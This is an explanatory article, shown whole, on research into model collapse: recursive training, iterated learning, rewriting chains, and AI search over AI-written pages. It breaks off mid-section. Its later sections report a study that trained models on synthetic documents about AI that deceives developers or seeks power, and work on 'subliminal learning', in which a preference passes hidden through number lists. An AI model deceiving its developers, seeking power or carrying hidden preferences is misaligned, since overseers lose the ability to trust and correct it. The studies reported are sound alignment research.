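Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights. They first fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or fragments of words) and had the model write the 64 tokens that follow each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they fine-tuned the next generation on it.

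They measured performance on real Wikipedia text by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so a lower score is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the score from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text lost some of this performance, which the paper reports as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

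Later generations of the model produced more sequences that the first model would have rated as highly probable, which fits a loss of rare content. They also produced a growing number of sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers thought repetitive phrasing might be causing the decline, so they penalised repetition, but perplexity doubled.

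The experiment shows that the loop can do damage within nine generations, but its design probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random, so it leaves out rare wording from the start. In the main version, they also discarded all the original data after the first round.

Alemohammad and colleagues studied image generators in 2023 and called the decline they found Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) describes the three loops they compared. In the first, each generation trained only on synthetic images. In the second, the training data also included a fixed set of real images. In the third, each generation also received new real images. Only the third loop avoided a decline.

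In the loop with a fixed set of real images, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images had doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Some researchers count this as collapse because the images got worse, while others disagree because the decline stopped.

### What changes when the old data stays

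The main reply to these experiments is that older text stays on the web after a model is trained. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two regimes. In the replace regime, each generation's output replaces the previous training data. In the accumulate regime, it is added to the original data and all earlier output.

The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new set of stories as large as the original, and the researchers then trained the next model from scratch. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation in the replace regime but stayed level or fell in the accumulate regime. This held for every model size and both temperatures they tried. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories, so the "real" data was itself AI-written,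 and the experiment measured how well the models preserved their starting material rather than human writing in particular.

Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which could have explained the result. The researchers therefore ran a version in which the data grew just as fast but was entirely synthetic. Performance still declined, though more slowly than in the plain replace regime, so keeping the original stories had a benefit beyond the amount of data.

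In a test on 200,000 photographs of faces, error rose slowly even when the data accumulated. The later generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories. This resembles slow drift more closely than the jackrabbit example does, because each face could look convincing while the range of faces narrowed.

The researchers explain the difference between the regimes with linear regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. There are d inputs, and the first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with new noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. The test error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true noise-free answers. For generation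 n it is:

replace: error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n

accumulate: error = σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Under accumulation, generation i supplies only a fraction 1/i of the data available at that point, so its contribution to the squared error scales as 1/i², which shrinks fast enough to keep the total finite. Under replacement, every generation adds its new error in full.

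With ten inputs, 111 examples per generation and σ² = 1, the results are:

| Training data | Error, generation 1 | Generation 10 | Generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Replace, with ever larger synthetic sets | 0.10 | About 0.29 | About 0.52 |
| Accumulate | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The middle row grows logarithmically, so it rises slowly but without limit. How much a synthetic-only dataset must grow to avoid this depends on the model. In one example with a biased estimate, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) found that the dataset had to grow faster than the square of the generation number.

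Under accumulation, the error ends up at most 64% above that of the first model, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero. The formula assumes that developers train on everything they have accumulated. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, argue that developers more often train on a selection from it, because computing power is limited. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error appears to stabilise in this case too, but that nobody had proved it by early 2025.

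### Why more data might stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion in a paper later presented at the 2025 ICLR conference. They also used linear regression, but they mixed real examples with synthetic ones that followed a slightly wrong rule. Let n be the total number of examples, p the synthetic share, and c² the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the true ones. When there are many examples per input, the error is approximately:

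error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduces the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged, so the error cannot fall below p²c². Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, and 10% of the data is synthetic. With 100 examples per input, the error is 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.02. With ten times as much data, it falls only to 0.011. Discarding the synthetic 10% of the original 100 examples per input would also reduce the error to about 0.011.

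According to the paper's abstract, as little as 1% synthetic data can cause strong collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a figure of 0.1%. Neither figure is a threshold, because any fixed share of synthetic data produces a floor. The floor's height is proportional to the square of the share, so it is a hundred times lower at 1% than at 10%. At 1%, a developer would notice it only with about 10,000 examples per input.

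The two results can both be correct because they rest on different assumptions:

| Assumption | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The number of generations | The size of one mixed training set |
| Real share of the data | Falls towards zero | Stays fixed |
| Source of the synthetic data's errors | Random noise in earlier training sets | A wrong rule that stays equally wrong |
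| Meaning of collapse | Error grows without limit | Error stops falling as data grows |

The source of the errors matters most. In the accumulate formula, a larger T makes every generation more accurate, so the errors in the synthetic data shrink with no permanent floor. But Dohmatob and colleagues keep c² fixed however much data the generating model learned from. Their appendix gives a formula for c² when the synthetic data comes from repeated retraining, and there c² also shrinks as the earlier training sets grow.

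AI text on the web probably contains both kinds of error. Gaps left by random sampling should shrink as models learn from more text. The habits that companies train into chatbots, such as a cheerful tone, do not go away just because the next chatbot has more training data, so a fixed c² is the more realistic assumption for them. The mathematics applies to any data that differs from what the model has to predict, so human-written advertising could create a floor in the same way.

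The language experiments give clearer evidence that synthetic text slows improvement than that it stops it completely. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and synthetic versions of them. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from adding more data, and the researchers expected an eventual plateau. In a separate test on synthetic stories alone, deeper models did better than shallower ones with fewer than about 10 billion tokens of training text but worse with more than about 30 billion, so a larger model is not reliably safer.

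*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same research group, explains how missing rare content could cause such a slowdown. It covers scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as their data and size grow. Much of what a model gains from a larger collection of human-written text is rare material that a smaller one lacked. If a generating model never produces that material, more of its output will not supply it. The group tested the theory on an arithmetic task and on text from Llama 2, another Meta model.

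### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Part of the dispute is about the word itself. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Three concern a model's average error on real data, which may jump sharply, rise at all, or grow without limit. Another is a change in scaling laws. The other four describe changes in what the model produces:

- its variety shrinks towards zero
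- whole groups of content disappear or blend together
- rare content disappears
- it produces content with no basis in the original data

The OPT-125m experiment meets some of these definitions and fails others. By Schaeffer and colleagues' reading, its perplexity rose and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, so the error did not grow without limit. But the jackrabbits count as content with no basis in the original data. In the Gaussian example, the distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean wanders. The shrinking variance, which most people associate with collapse, contributes only a limited amount.

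Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions are unlikely, because real training sets are growing, their quality is improving, and synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it. They add that, in the simple die-like model, the time to total collapse grows with the size of the dataset. With as much text as the public web holds, developers could train trillions of models before one output replaced all the others. This is a good argument against total collapse, but it doesn't rule out the loss of rare content, since a statement that appears only once can vanish in the first generation.

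Their forecast reflects this difference. They expect average performance to hold up but some rare content to disappear, and they do not know how much or how quickly. Two of the paper's four authors, Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation study, so the forecast is not an independent check on it. But the four authors concede that a model can keep a good average score while the range of what it writes narrows, which is the point that matters most for an information commons.

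### Can one real data point prevent collapse?

One result seems to make collapse very easy to prevent. In *Lost in Retraining* (2025; published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026), Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi studied exponential families, a class of probability distributions that includes the Gaussian, the Poisson and the coin toss. These models always collapse when they are trained by maximum likelihood on only their own data. Adding a single outside data point to each round of training can prevent this, even if the model's own data outnumbers that point by a million to one.

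Suppose each model estimates a coin's chance of heads from tosses that the previous model generated. On average, the next estimate equals the current one (mathematicians call this a martingale), so nothing pulls the estimate back towards the truth. It wanders until it reaches 0% or 100%, then stays there because every later toss comes out the same. If each model is also trained on some tosses of the real coin, the missing side can reappear, so the estimate never gets permanently stuck.

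One outside data point per generation is enough to keep a model from collapsing, but keeping it accurate takes many more. For a fair coin, the researchers' formula implies that with one outside toss per generation, the model's long-run estimate of the chance of heads is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. With ten outside tosses per generation, the estimate's standard deviation around 50% is about 11 percentage points, and with a hundred it is about 3.5 points. These figures are nearly the same for any large number of tosses that the model generates for itself.

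It can also help to use a prior, which is an assumption built into the fitting procedure that pulls estimates away from extreme values. Many practical training methods include something similar. But in the researchers' Poisson example, the estimated average count still fell to zero with a prior alone, whereas outside data prevented this. A prior also pulls the model towards whatever the designer assumed, which may not match the world.

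King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) reports a similar effect in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network. The team had not yet tested it on larger, more complex models. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and its own analysis suggests that models need more human data than earlier work implied. The two findings are compatible if preventing a total freeze takes very little real data and preserving the full distribution takes much more.

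### Models that learn from one another

Most of this research studies one family of models trained on its own output, but the web contains text from many families. Vu and colleagues modelled several companies that each start with some shared public data and some private data. The companies publish text from their models, collect the text that all of them published, and train again on a mixture of that text and their original data.

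Their theory and experiments with language models both showed a benefit and a drawback. If one company has good medical data and another has good legal data, each company's model can learn something about the other's field from the published text. This can make the models more accurate, but it also makes them more alike. A test that scored each model separately would show the improvement but not the loss of variety between them.

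*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats such a system as a network in which each link carries data from one model to another. In the cases it covers, a model collapses if and only if a chain of links connects it to an unstable data source. A model can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing if the model producing the text draws only on stable sources. Developers can rarely trace these chains for text on the web.

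No one has yet directly tested the whole process at the scale of today's leading models. Apart from the Llama 2 work, the language experiments described here with published model sizes used models of at most about 200 million weights, because retraining a large model many times is expensive. Shumailov and colleagues decided against a larger version partly because of its carbon emissions. The experiments on small models show how the loss happens, but how fast it would happen in a frontier model remains uncertain.

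### How checking changes the outcome

Everything so far assumes that developers train on synthetic text without checking it. Checking it first can reverse the result, because a good check adds information that the model did not have. Suppose a model answers 1,000 arithmetic problems and gets 600 right. Training the next model on all the answers would teach it many errors, but using a calculator to remove the 400 wrong ones would leave a training set more accurate than the model that wrote it.

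An imperfect check can still make the dataset more accurate. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, a check that accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones leaves 540 right and 40 wrong, which raises accuracy from 60% to 93%. A check that accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would shrink the dataset without making it more accurate.

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) cites studies in which selecting synthetic data with a verifier, or adding new real data, prevented the decline. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* shows that correcting synthetic data instead of discarding it can also stabilise the loop, and lists human review and programmed expert knowledge as possible ways to correct it.

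Developers can also choose what to generate. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that finds the skills a language model lacks and creates new exercises for them, with some randomness so that the exercises do not all resemble the model's most probable output. This addresses the cause of the die's decline more directly than a quality check does, because it produces material that ordinary sampling would leave out.

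Checks work best when a question has a clear right answer, as in arithmetic or code that developers can run. They are much weaker for history, politics or style. Selection can also reduce variety as well as preserve it. For example, a reviewer who always prefers a clear, balanced summary may improve each document while removing unusual views from the collection.

### Filtering text from the web

Developers know which documents they generated themselves, but AI text from the web is usually unlabeled. They can run a detector and remove whatever it flags. Suppose 328 of 1,000 English pages contain AI text, close to the share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026. If the detector catches 73% of those pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human ones, it removes about 239 AI pages and 30 human pages. About 12% of the remaining pages still contain AI text.

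In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula, this would lower the error floor by about 86%, because the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share. The estimate assumes the AI pages that escape the filter are no worse than the ones it catches. The 30 lost human pages may matter too, because if the detector tends to flag unusual writing, filtering will remove some of the rare content it was meant to protect.

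Using only pages from before ChatGPT's release avoids most of this uncertainty. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading AI companies already have such collections. But an old archive contains nothing about later events, so a model trained only on it would keep its variety but become steadily more out of date. Developers therefore need some recent text, which contains the highest share of AI-generated writing.

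### Why deliberate synthetic training has not ruined current models

Developers have deliberately used synthetic text for years. Microsoft's Phi models are a well-documented example. According to Vu and colleagues, Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 on synthetic "textbook" material, computer code, and posts from a programming forum. For later versions, the developers added web pages and more synthetic data to fill gaps in the models' mathematical skills.

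Training a small model on textbooks written by a larger one differs from the loops that cause collapse in several ways. The small model is one step away from human data, whereas the collapse experiments repeated that step many times. The larger model has usually learned from far more human text than the small one could use directly. Developers also choose the subjects, discard poor results and mix in other sources. In the die example, this is like copying a die once from millions of rolls and then checking the copy for missing faces.

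Training sets have also grown quickly. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion. This growth makes it easier to keep old human text while adding new human and model-written text, which is much closer to the accumulate regime than to the replace regime.

The success of these models is good evidence that synthetic text is not harmful in itself. It is weaker evidence that training on such text preserves variety and rare knowledge, since a model that has lost many obscure facts can still answer most test questions well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated training on purely synthetic data brought diminishing and eventually negative returns, and others in which relying on only a few synthetic sources made models more fragile. It also reports that small models trained on a larger model's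 output often fail on rare knowledge.

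## Why does drift tend to go in one direction?

Drift goes in one direction when the writers who pass a text along share a preference, because each rewrite then moves the text a little further in the same direction. Random copying errors also remove variety, as happened with the re-weighted die, but which view survives is a matter of chance. One way to tell these two causes apart is to run the process many times from different starting points. If the runs all end in the same place, something other than chance is moving them there.

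Some of the loss in retrained models is close to purely random. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) trained successive generations of a very simple model, which predicts each word mainly from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and Melville's *Moby-Dick*. It also calculated how many rare words would survive if each generation just drew words at random from the last. On a scale where 1 is the first model's coverage of rare words, the calculation was never off by more than 0.028. It was less accurate for OPT-125m, which lost more rare words than chance predicted at the first copy and fewer afterwards. A likely reason is that OPT-125m was pretrained, so unlike the simpler model, it was already more likely to produce some wordings than others.

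### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, each learner learns from an earlier learner's output and then produces output for the next. Researchers have used the idea to study invented languages and birdsong (*Iterated Learning*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). The central mathematical result comes from *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007). In their model, every learner starts with a prior, the probability of each possible belief before any evidence. The learner uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities on the evidence it receives. It then picks one belief at random according to the updated probabilities, called the posterior, and uses that belief to produce evidence for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chance of a learner holding a belief converges to that belief's prior probability, whatever the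 chain started with.

Suppose there are two ways to frame a subject, A and B, and every learner's prior is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A learner who holds A writes an A-style sentence 90% of the time and a B-style sentence 10% of the time, and the reverse is true for B. The next learner reads one sentence. The posterior probability of A is then:

after an A-style sentence: (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 95%

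after a B-style sentence: (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 21%

Now start 1,000 separate chains, with A in 100 of them and B in 900. The first learners write 180 A-style sentences and 820 B-style ones. About 172 readers of the A-style sentences adopt A, and so do about 169 readers of the B-style sentences. A's share has risen from 10% to 34% in one step, and it keeps rising:

| Step | Share holding A |
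|---|---|
| Start | 10% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 4 | 62% |
| 10 | 70% |

Nobody in the chain lies or reasons badly. A single B-style sentence is limited evidence, so about a fifth of its readers still choose A, the framing they favoured at the outset. The share of chains holding A stops at 70% because as many chains then switch to A as switch away from it. When 700 of the 1,000 chains hold A, learners write 660 A-style sentences and 340 B-style ones. A is then adopted by 630 readers of the A-style sentences and 70 readers of the B-style ones, which keeps the total at 700.

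Reading more from the previous learner slows the drift but does not change where it ends. If each learner reads three sentences from the learner before it, A reaches only 17% after the first step and takes 35 steps instead of 8 to come within a percentage point of 70%. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the prior affects the result at every step, while the original content is a single piece of information.

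Griffiths and Kalish treat a prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner would need before adopting a belief. It need not be a conscious opinion. For a language model, a prior can mean anything that makes one wording or conclusion more likely than another, including the habits that companies train into chatbots.

Experiments with people give the prediction some support. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a 2007 study in which participants learned how one quantity depended on another, then passed on their answers for the next participants to learn from. Within four generations, the answers had settled on a straight upward line, regardless of the relationship they started with.

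### When the result holds

The proof assumes that all learners have the same prior, that each learns only from the previous learner's output, and that any belief can lead to any other. It also assumes that learners pick a belief at random in proportion to its probability. Learners who always pick the most probable belief can reach a different result.

In the example, learners who always pick the more probable framing would copy the style of the sentence they read. A's share would settle at 50% for any prior between 0.5 and 0.9, and above 0.9 every learner would choose A from the first step. But if half of all sentences fit both framings equally well, these learners would choose A whenever they read such a sentence, and A's share would settle at about 92%. Learners who pick at random would still end at 70%. A mild preference can therefore lead nearly all learners to the same framing when much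 of the text is ambiguous.

Language models do not all behave the same way here. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, told models how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked them to predict the number in 100. A program then simulated ten new tosses at the predicted rate, and the model used that result to make its next prediction. GPT-4o-mini mostly repeated the proportion it had seen, so its chains of predictions drifted until they stuck at all heads or all tails, with the starting count determining the odds of each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's predictions centred on 50% whatever the starting count. In a second task about life expectancy, every model settled on similar answers wherever the chain began.

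GPT-4o's coin chains nearly always ended at 100% heads. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could get stuck only at 100%. Cui and Yu warn that someone who saw only the end of a chain like this might infer a "false prior", in this case a belief that coins always land heads. These were models from 2024, but the warning applies to any chain, because where a chain ends depends on the procedure as well as the model's preferences.

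### What outside evidence does to the end point

The pull towards the prior weakens if some learners look at the world instead of at earlier output. Suppose that B is the accurate framing and that direct observation gives B-style evidence 90% of the time. Let w be the share of learners at each step who learn from observation instead of from the previous learner. With one sentence or observation each, A's long-run share is:

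share of A = 0.281 / (1 − 0.599 × (1 − w))

Here 0.281 is the chance that a learner adopts A after receiving evidence from a B source, and 0.599 is the fraction of the gap to 70% that remains after a step without observation. The table also includes the result when each learner has three sentences or observations.

| Learners who observe the world | A's long-run share, one piece of evidence each | A's long-run share, three pieces each |
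|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| 10% | 61% | 39% |
| 20% | 54% | 27% |
| 50% | 40% | 14% |
| All | 28% | 8% |

A small share of outside evidence has little effect when each learner takes in only one item, but a much larger effect when each takes in three, because the internal pull is then slower and the observations have more time to accumulate. Outside evidence therefore moves the end point towards the truth by an amount that depends on how faithfully learners pass it on.

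*Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world* (Perfors and Navarro, 2011) showed a similar effect with people. Participants learned made-up words for squares of different sizes and shades, and each participant's answers were used to teach the next. When the squares fell into two groups by size, the final words divided them by size, and when they fell into dark and light groups, the final words divided them by shade. Everyone saw the squares, so the way they were grouped influenced the language again at each step. Each condition had only two chains of 20 people, but both pairs of chains showed this pattern.

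### What changes when models rewrite text in a chain

The most direct tests on language models resemble the game of telephone. A model rewrites a text, a fresh copy rewrites the result, and so on. The model's weights never change, so any drift comes from the repeated rewriting.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 such chains of 50 steps each, using six models, 20 human-written starting texts and three instructions. They scored each text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. To look for a pull, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its starting score:

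final score = intercept + slope × starting score

If the slope is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point, called an attractor. Its position is the intercept divided by (1 − slope), and its strength is 1 minus the absolute value of the slope. For example, with an intercept of 0.4 and a slope of 0.2, a text that starts at −1 ends one chain at 0.2, and a text that starts at +1 ends it at 0.6. Further chains would bring both closer to 0.5.

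Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition. The definition is loose, because on a scale with fixed ends even random changes tend to move extreme texts inwards. Toxicity had the strongest attractor of the four properties, and it is harder to explain this way because scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero, at one end of the scale.

Different models did not always drift in the same direction. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B made them longer. A commons that many models write may therefore drift strongly on properties where the models share a tendency, such as avoiding rude language, and less predictably on others. A single rewrite can also fail to show where a chain will end. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps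 Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after companies trained them to follow instructions. The training strengthened the pull towards low toxicity and made texts settle at a shorter length. It did not very significantly change where toxicity and positivity settled, so this training may account for only part of the pull.

### How far a newer model moves a text

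In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) used longer chains and a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each of 100 steps, they instructed the model to share the important parts of the text with the next AI agent. They ran 100 chains for each starting text or condition.

| Property | Start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a news article | 195 words | About 50 words |
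| Details surviving from the article | 26 | 8.8 |
| Spread of certainty across ten texts, on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.8 points | 0.6 points |
| Viewpoints in a text on data privacy | 3 | 0.9 |
| Privacy texts that acknowledge trade-offs | 100% | 59% |
| Tone of texts expressing disgust, from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive) | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Tone of angry texts | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Tone of joyful texts | 7.0 | 6.8 |

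One way to test for a steady pull is to start from many different points, and the certainty test comes close to doing this. Ten texts made the same factual claims about artificial sweeteners, in language that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". The hedged versions became more confident and the assertive versions less so, until all ten scored near 4.4 for certainty, with a faint trace of their original order.

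Hedges and claims were among the first details to disappear from the news article, and half of them were lost after a single step. The town's name survived in every chain. The article had quoted a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase, and a reader at the end of a chain might see the budget without the warning. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, so it can matter even when a text passes through fewer than 100 systems.

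Negative emotion moved towards neutral while joy hardly changed, which fits the rise in positive sentiment on the web. In political texts about housing and a campus speaker, arguments for the proposals kept 19% of their content and arguments against them kept 20%. The difference was larger between arguments that people usually find persuasive, which kept 25%, and weaker ones, which kept 14%. When each argument was passed on by itself, this advantage was small for housing and absent for the campus speaker, so weaker arguments were at a disadvantage mainly when they had to share space with other arguments.

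Readers noticed some of the changes but tended to trust the rewritten texts. Those who read the rewritten news article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original. But readers rated the rewritten sweetener texts as more credible than the originals, whether the originals were hedged or assertive. If people republish the texts they find most credible, they would reinforce the models' tendency to shift texts towards moderate confidence.

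The study used one model and one relay instruction. That instruction was to pass on the important parts, which encouraged the model to leave things out. An instruction to preserve every caveat might have given different results.

### Which instructions reduce the movement

The pull is stronger when the task allows more freedom. Perez and colleagues had some chains rephrase the text without changing its meaning, some take inspiration from it, and some continue it. The attractors were strongest with "continue" and weakest with "rephrase", which changed the spread of positive and negative texts very little. Further experiments that varied only how much freedom the instruction allowed showed the same pattern. On this evidence, a tool that paraphrases a page should cause less drift per step than an agent that uses the page as a starting point for a new one.

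The intended audience also affects the direction of drift. After 100 steps in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, 96% of the anxious texts still read mainly as anxious. The researchers then asked the model to share the text with a human reader, and after that one rewrite only 27% still read that way. More than half had become hopeful. The instruction did not mention tone, so the most likely explanation is that the model treats a reassuring tone as part of being helpful to people.

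Telling a writer to be careful may not be enough. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) reports tests of chains of eight agents on 56 small puzzle programs with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and left the next a note of up to 300 characters, which was enough space to state all the rules. After eight rounds, the chain did about as well as a single agent that kept its whole history did after about four. Asking writers to record their evidence, revise the inherited note or keep a structured ledger made little difference.

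Giving writers access to the original record worked much better. When each writer could read the full record of earlier rounds, instead of only the previous note and its own round, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the puzzles where the loss was largest. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of a puzzle's facts stated in the notes rose from 24% to 47%. Rereading the record is a practical way to add outside evidence at every step, and it gives each writer a chance to correct an earlier interpretation that a summary of a summary would pass on.

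Using a variety of models is a less reliable remedy. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that adding languages or models to translation chains often increased the distortion. Different models' habits may shift the text in different directions, but these shifts won't necessarily cancel out.

### The same pull in retraining

Retraining can also make different starting texts converge. Guo and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models for ten generations, each on the previous generation's output. They started from the same base model each time, so every learner had the same prior, as the theory requires.

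The researchers measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammar. When they started with ordinary human text, the score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. With artificial text whose grammar was perfectly regular, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33, close to the final score for human text.

Filtering preserved the grammatical structure only when it selected for text that communicated something. Keeping the 70% of passages from which a larger model could best recover and use the content worked, but keeping a random 70% did not.

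### How text about AI affects later models

A model's habits come partly from its training text, so a shift in the shared information can change the preferences of the next generation of models that write to it. Text about AI is a useful test case because researchers can measure whether a model behaves like the AI systems described in its training text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they kept the web text and added synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, equal to about 1% of the training data. One set of documents described aligned AI systems, which acted as their developers intended, and the other described misaligned ones, which did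 things like deceive their developers or seek power.

Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 short scenarios. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these. The researchers held out the rest to test whether the effect would generalise.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
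| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect that carried over to new scenarios, while those about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not. The improvement after removing AI text suggests that ordinary web writing about AI makes models somewhat more likely to choose misaligned actions. But the filter also removed nearly every example of an AI system facing a serious decision, so the filtered and unfiltered text differ in more than tone.

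The researchers then gave all four models identical post-training, in which developers teach a model to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests. This reduced the differences between the models but did not remove them. With a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the input) that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on aligned examples made 9% misaligned choices, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on misaligned examples also ended up better aligned than the ordinary one, which weakens the case that pessimistic writing about AI is self-fulfilling. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added similar documents only near the end of training, the increase in misalignment lasted through post-training.

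This is good evidence that a small share of text on one subject can change how a model acts on that subject, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary drift. Each covered scenario had about 2,800 synthetic documents, all pointing the same way, and web writing is rarely that concentrated. The models were small, each version had only one training run, and choosing between two options is much simpler than acting as an agent. The researchers also did not complete the loop by having the trained models write the next generation's documents.

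### Subliminal learning

Text may also carry a preference that no reader could find in it. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

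Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student started from the same pretrained base model. This may be because such models have similar weights, so a small adjustment that makes the student imitate the teacher's numbers can also move it towards the teacher's other habits.

In a later replication, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They could transfer more animal preferences than Cloud and colleagues had, but only when the added set was neither too small nor too large. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's weights instead.

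The effect also depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. In one setup, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt used in training, up from 9% before training. With a different prompt the figure was 20%, and with no prompt it was 13%.

These limits make subliminal learning an unlikely cause of drift across the web, where text comes from many unrelated models and pretraining adjusts all the weights. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on the output of another model with the same base. In that case, removing every visible mention of an unwanted preference might not stop it from spreading. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but Nief and colleagues could not determine how far their explanation applies to those models because OpenAI does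 not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

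## What happens when AI systems search a web that AI systems write?

Search can feed AI-written text back into AI answers without any model being retrained. Search engines usually index a page made from a model's answer within days, and a chatbot can then read the page and repeat its content in new answers. In simulations, this loop fills search results with AI text and makes a model's answers to the same question nearly identical, usually without making them less accurate. The evidence from the real web is weaker, partly because people keep publishing new pages.

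### From the pool to the cited sources

When an AI system uses web search to answer a question, a ranking program picks a few results from the pages on the subject, and the model then cites some of those results. The share of AI-written text can grow at either step. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, use "retrieval collapse" to mean the state in which AI-written documents dominate the results and sources become less diverse.

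The three researchers, who work at the South Korean search company Naver, took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions with reference answers. They saved ten pages from a Google search for each question, then added one synthetic page per question in each of 20 rounds. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote every synthetic page by merging some of the original ten and adding their most distinctive keywords, much as a site seeking search traffic might.

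Two ranking programs then chose the top ten pages. One was BM25, a formula that scores a page by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. The other was GPT-5-nano. A separate copy of GPT-5-nano answered the question from the ten results and cited the ones it used.

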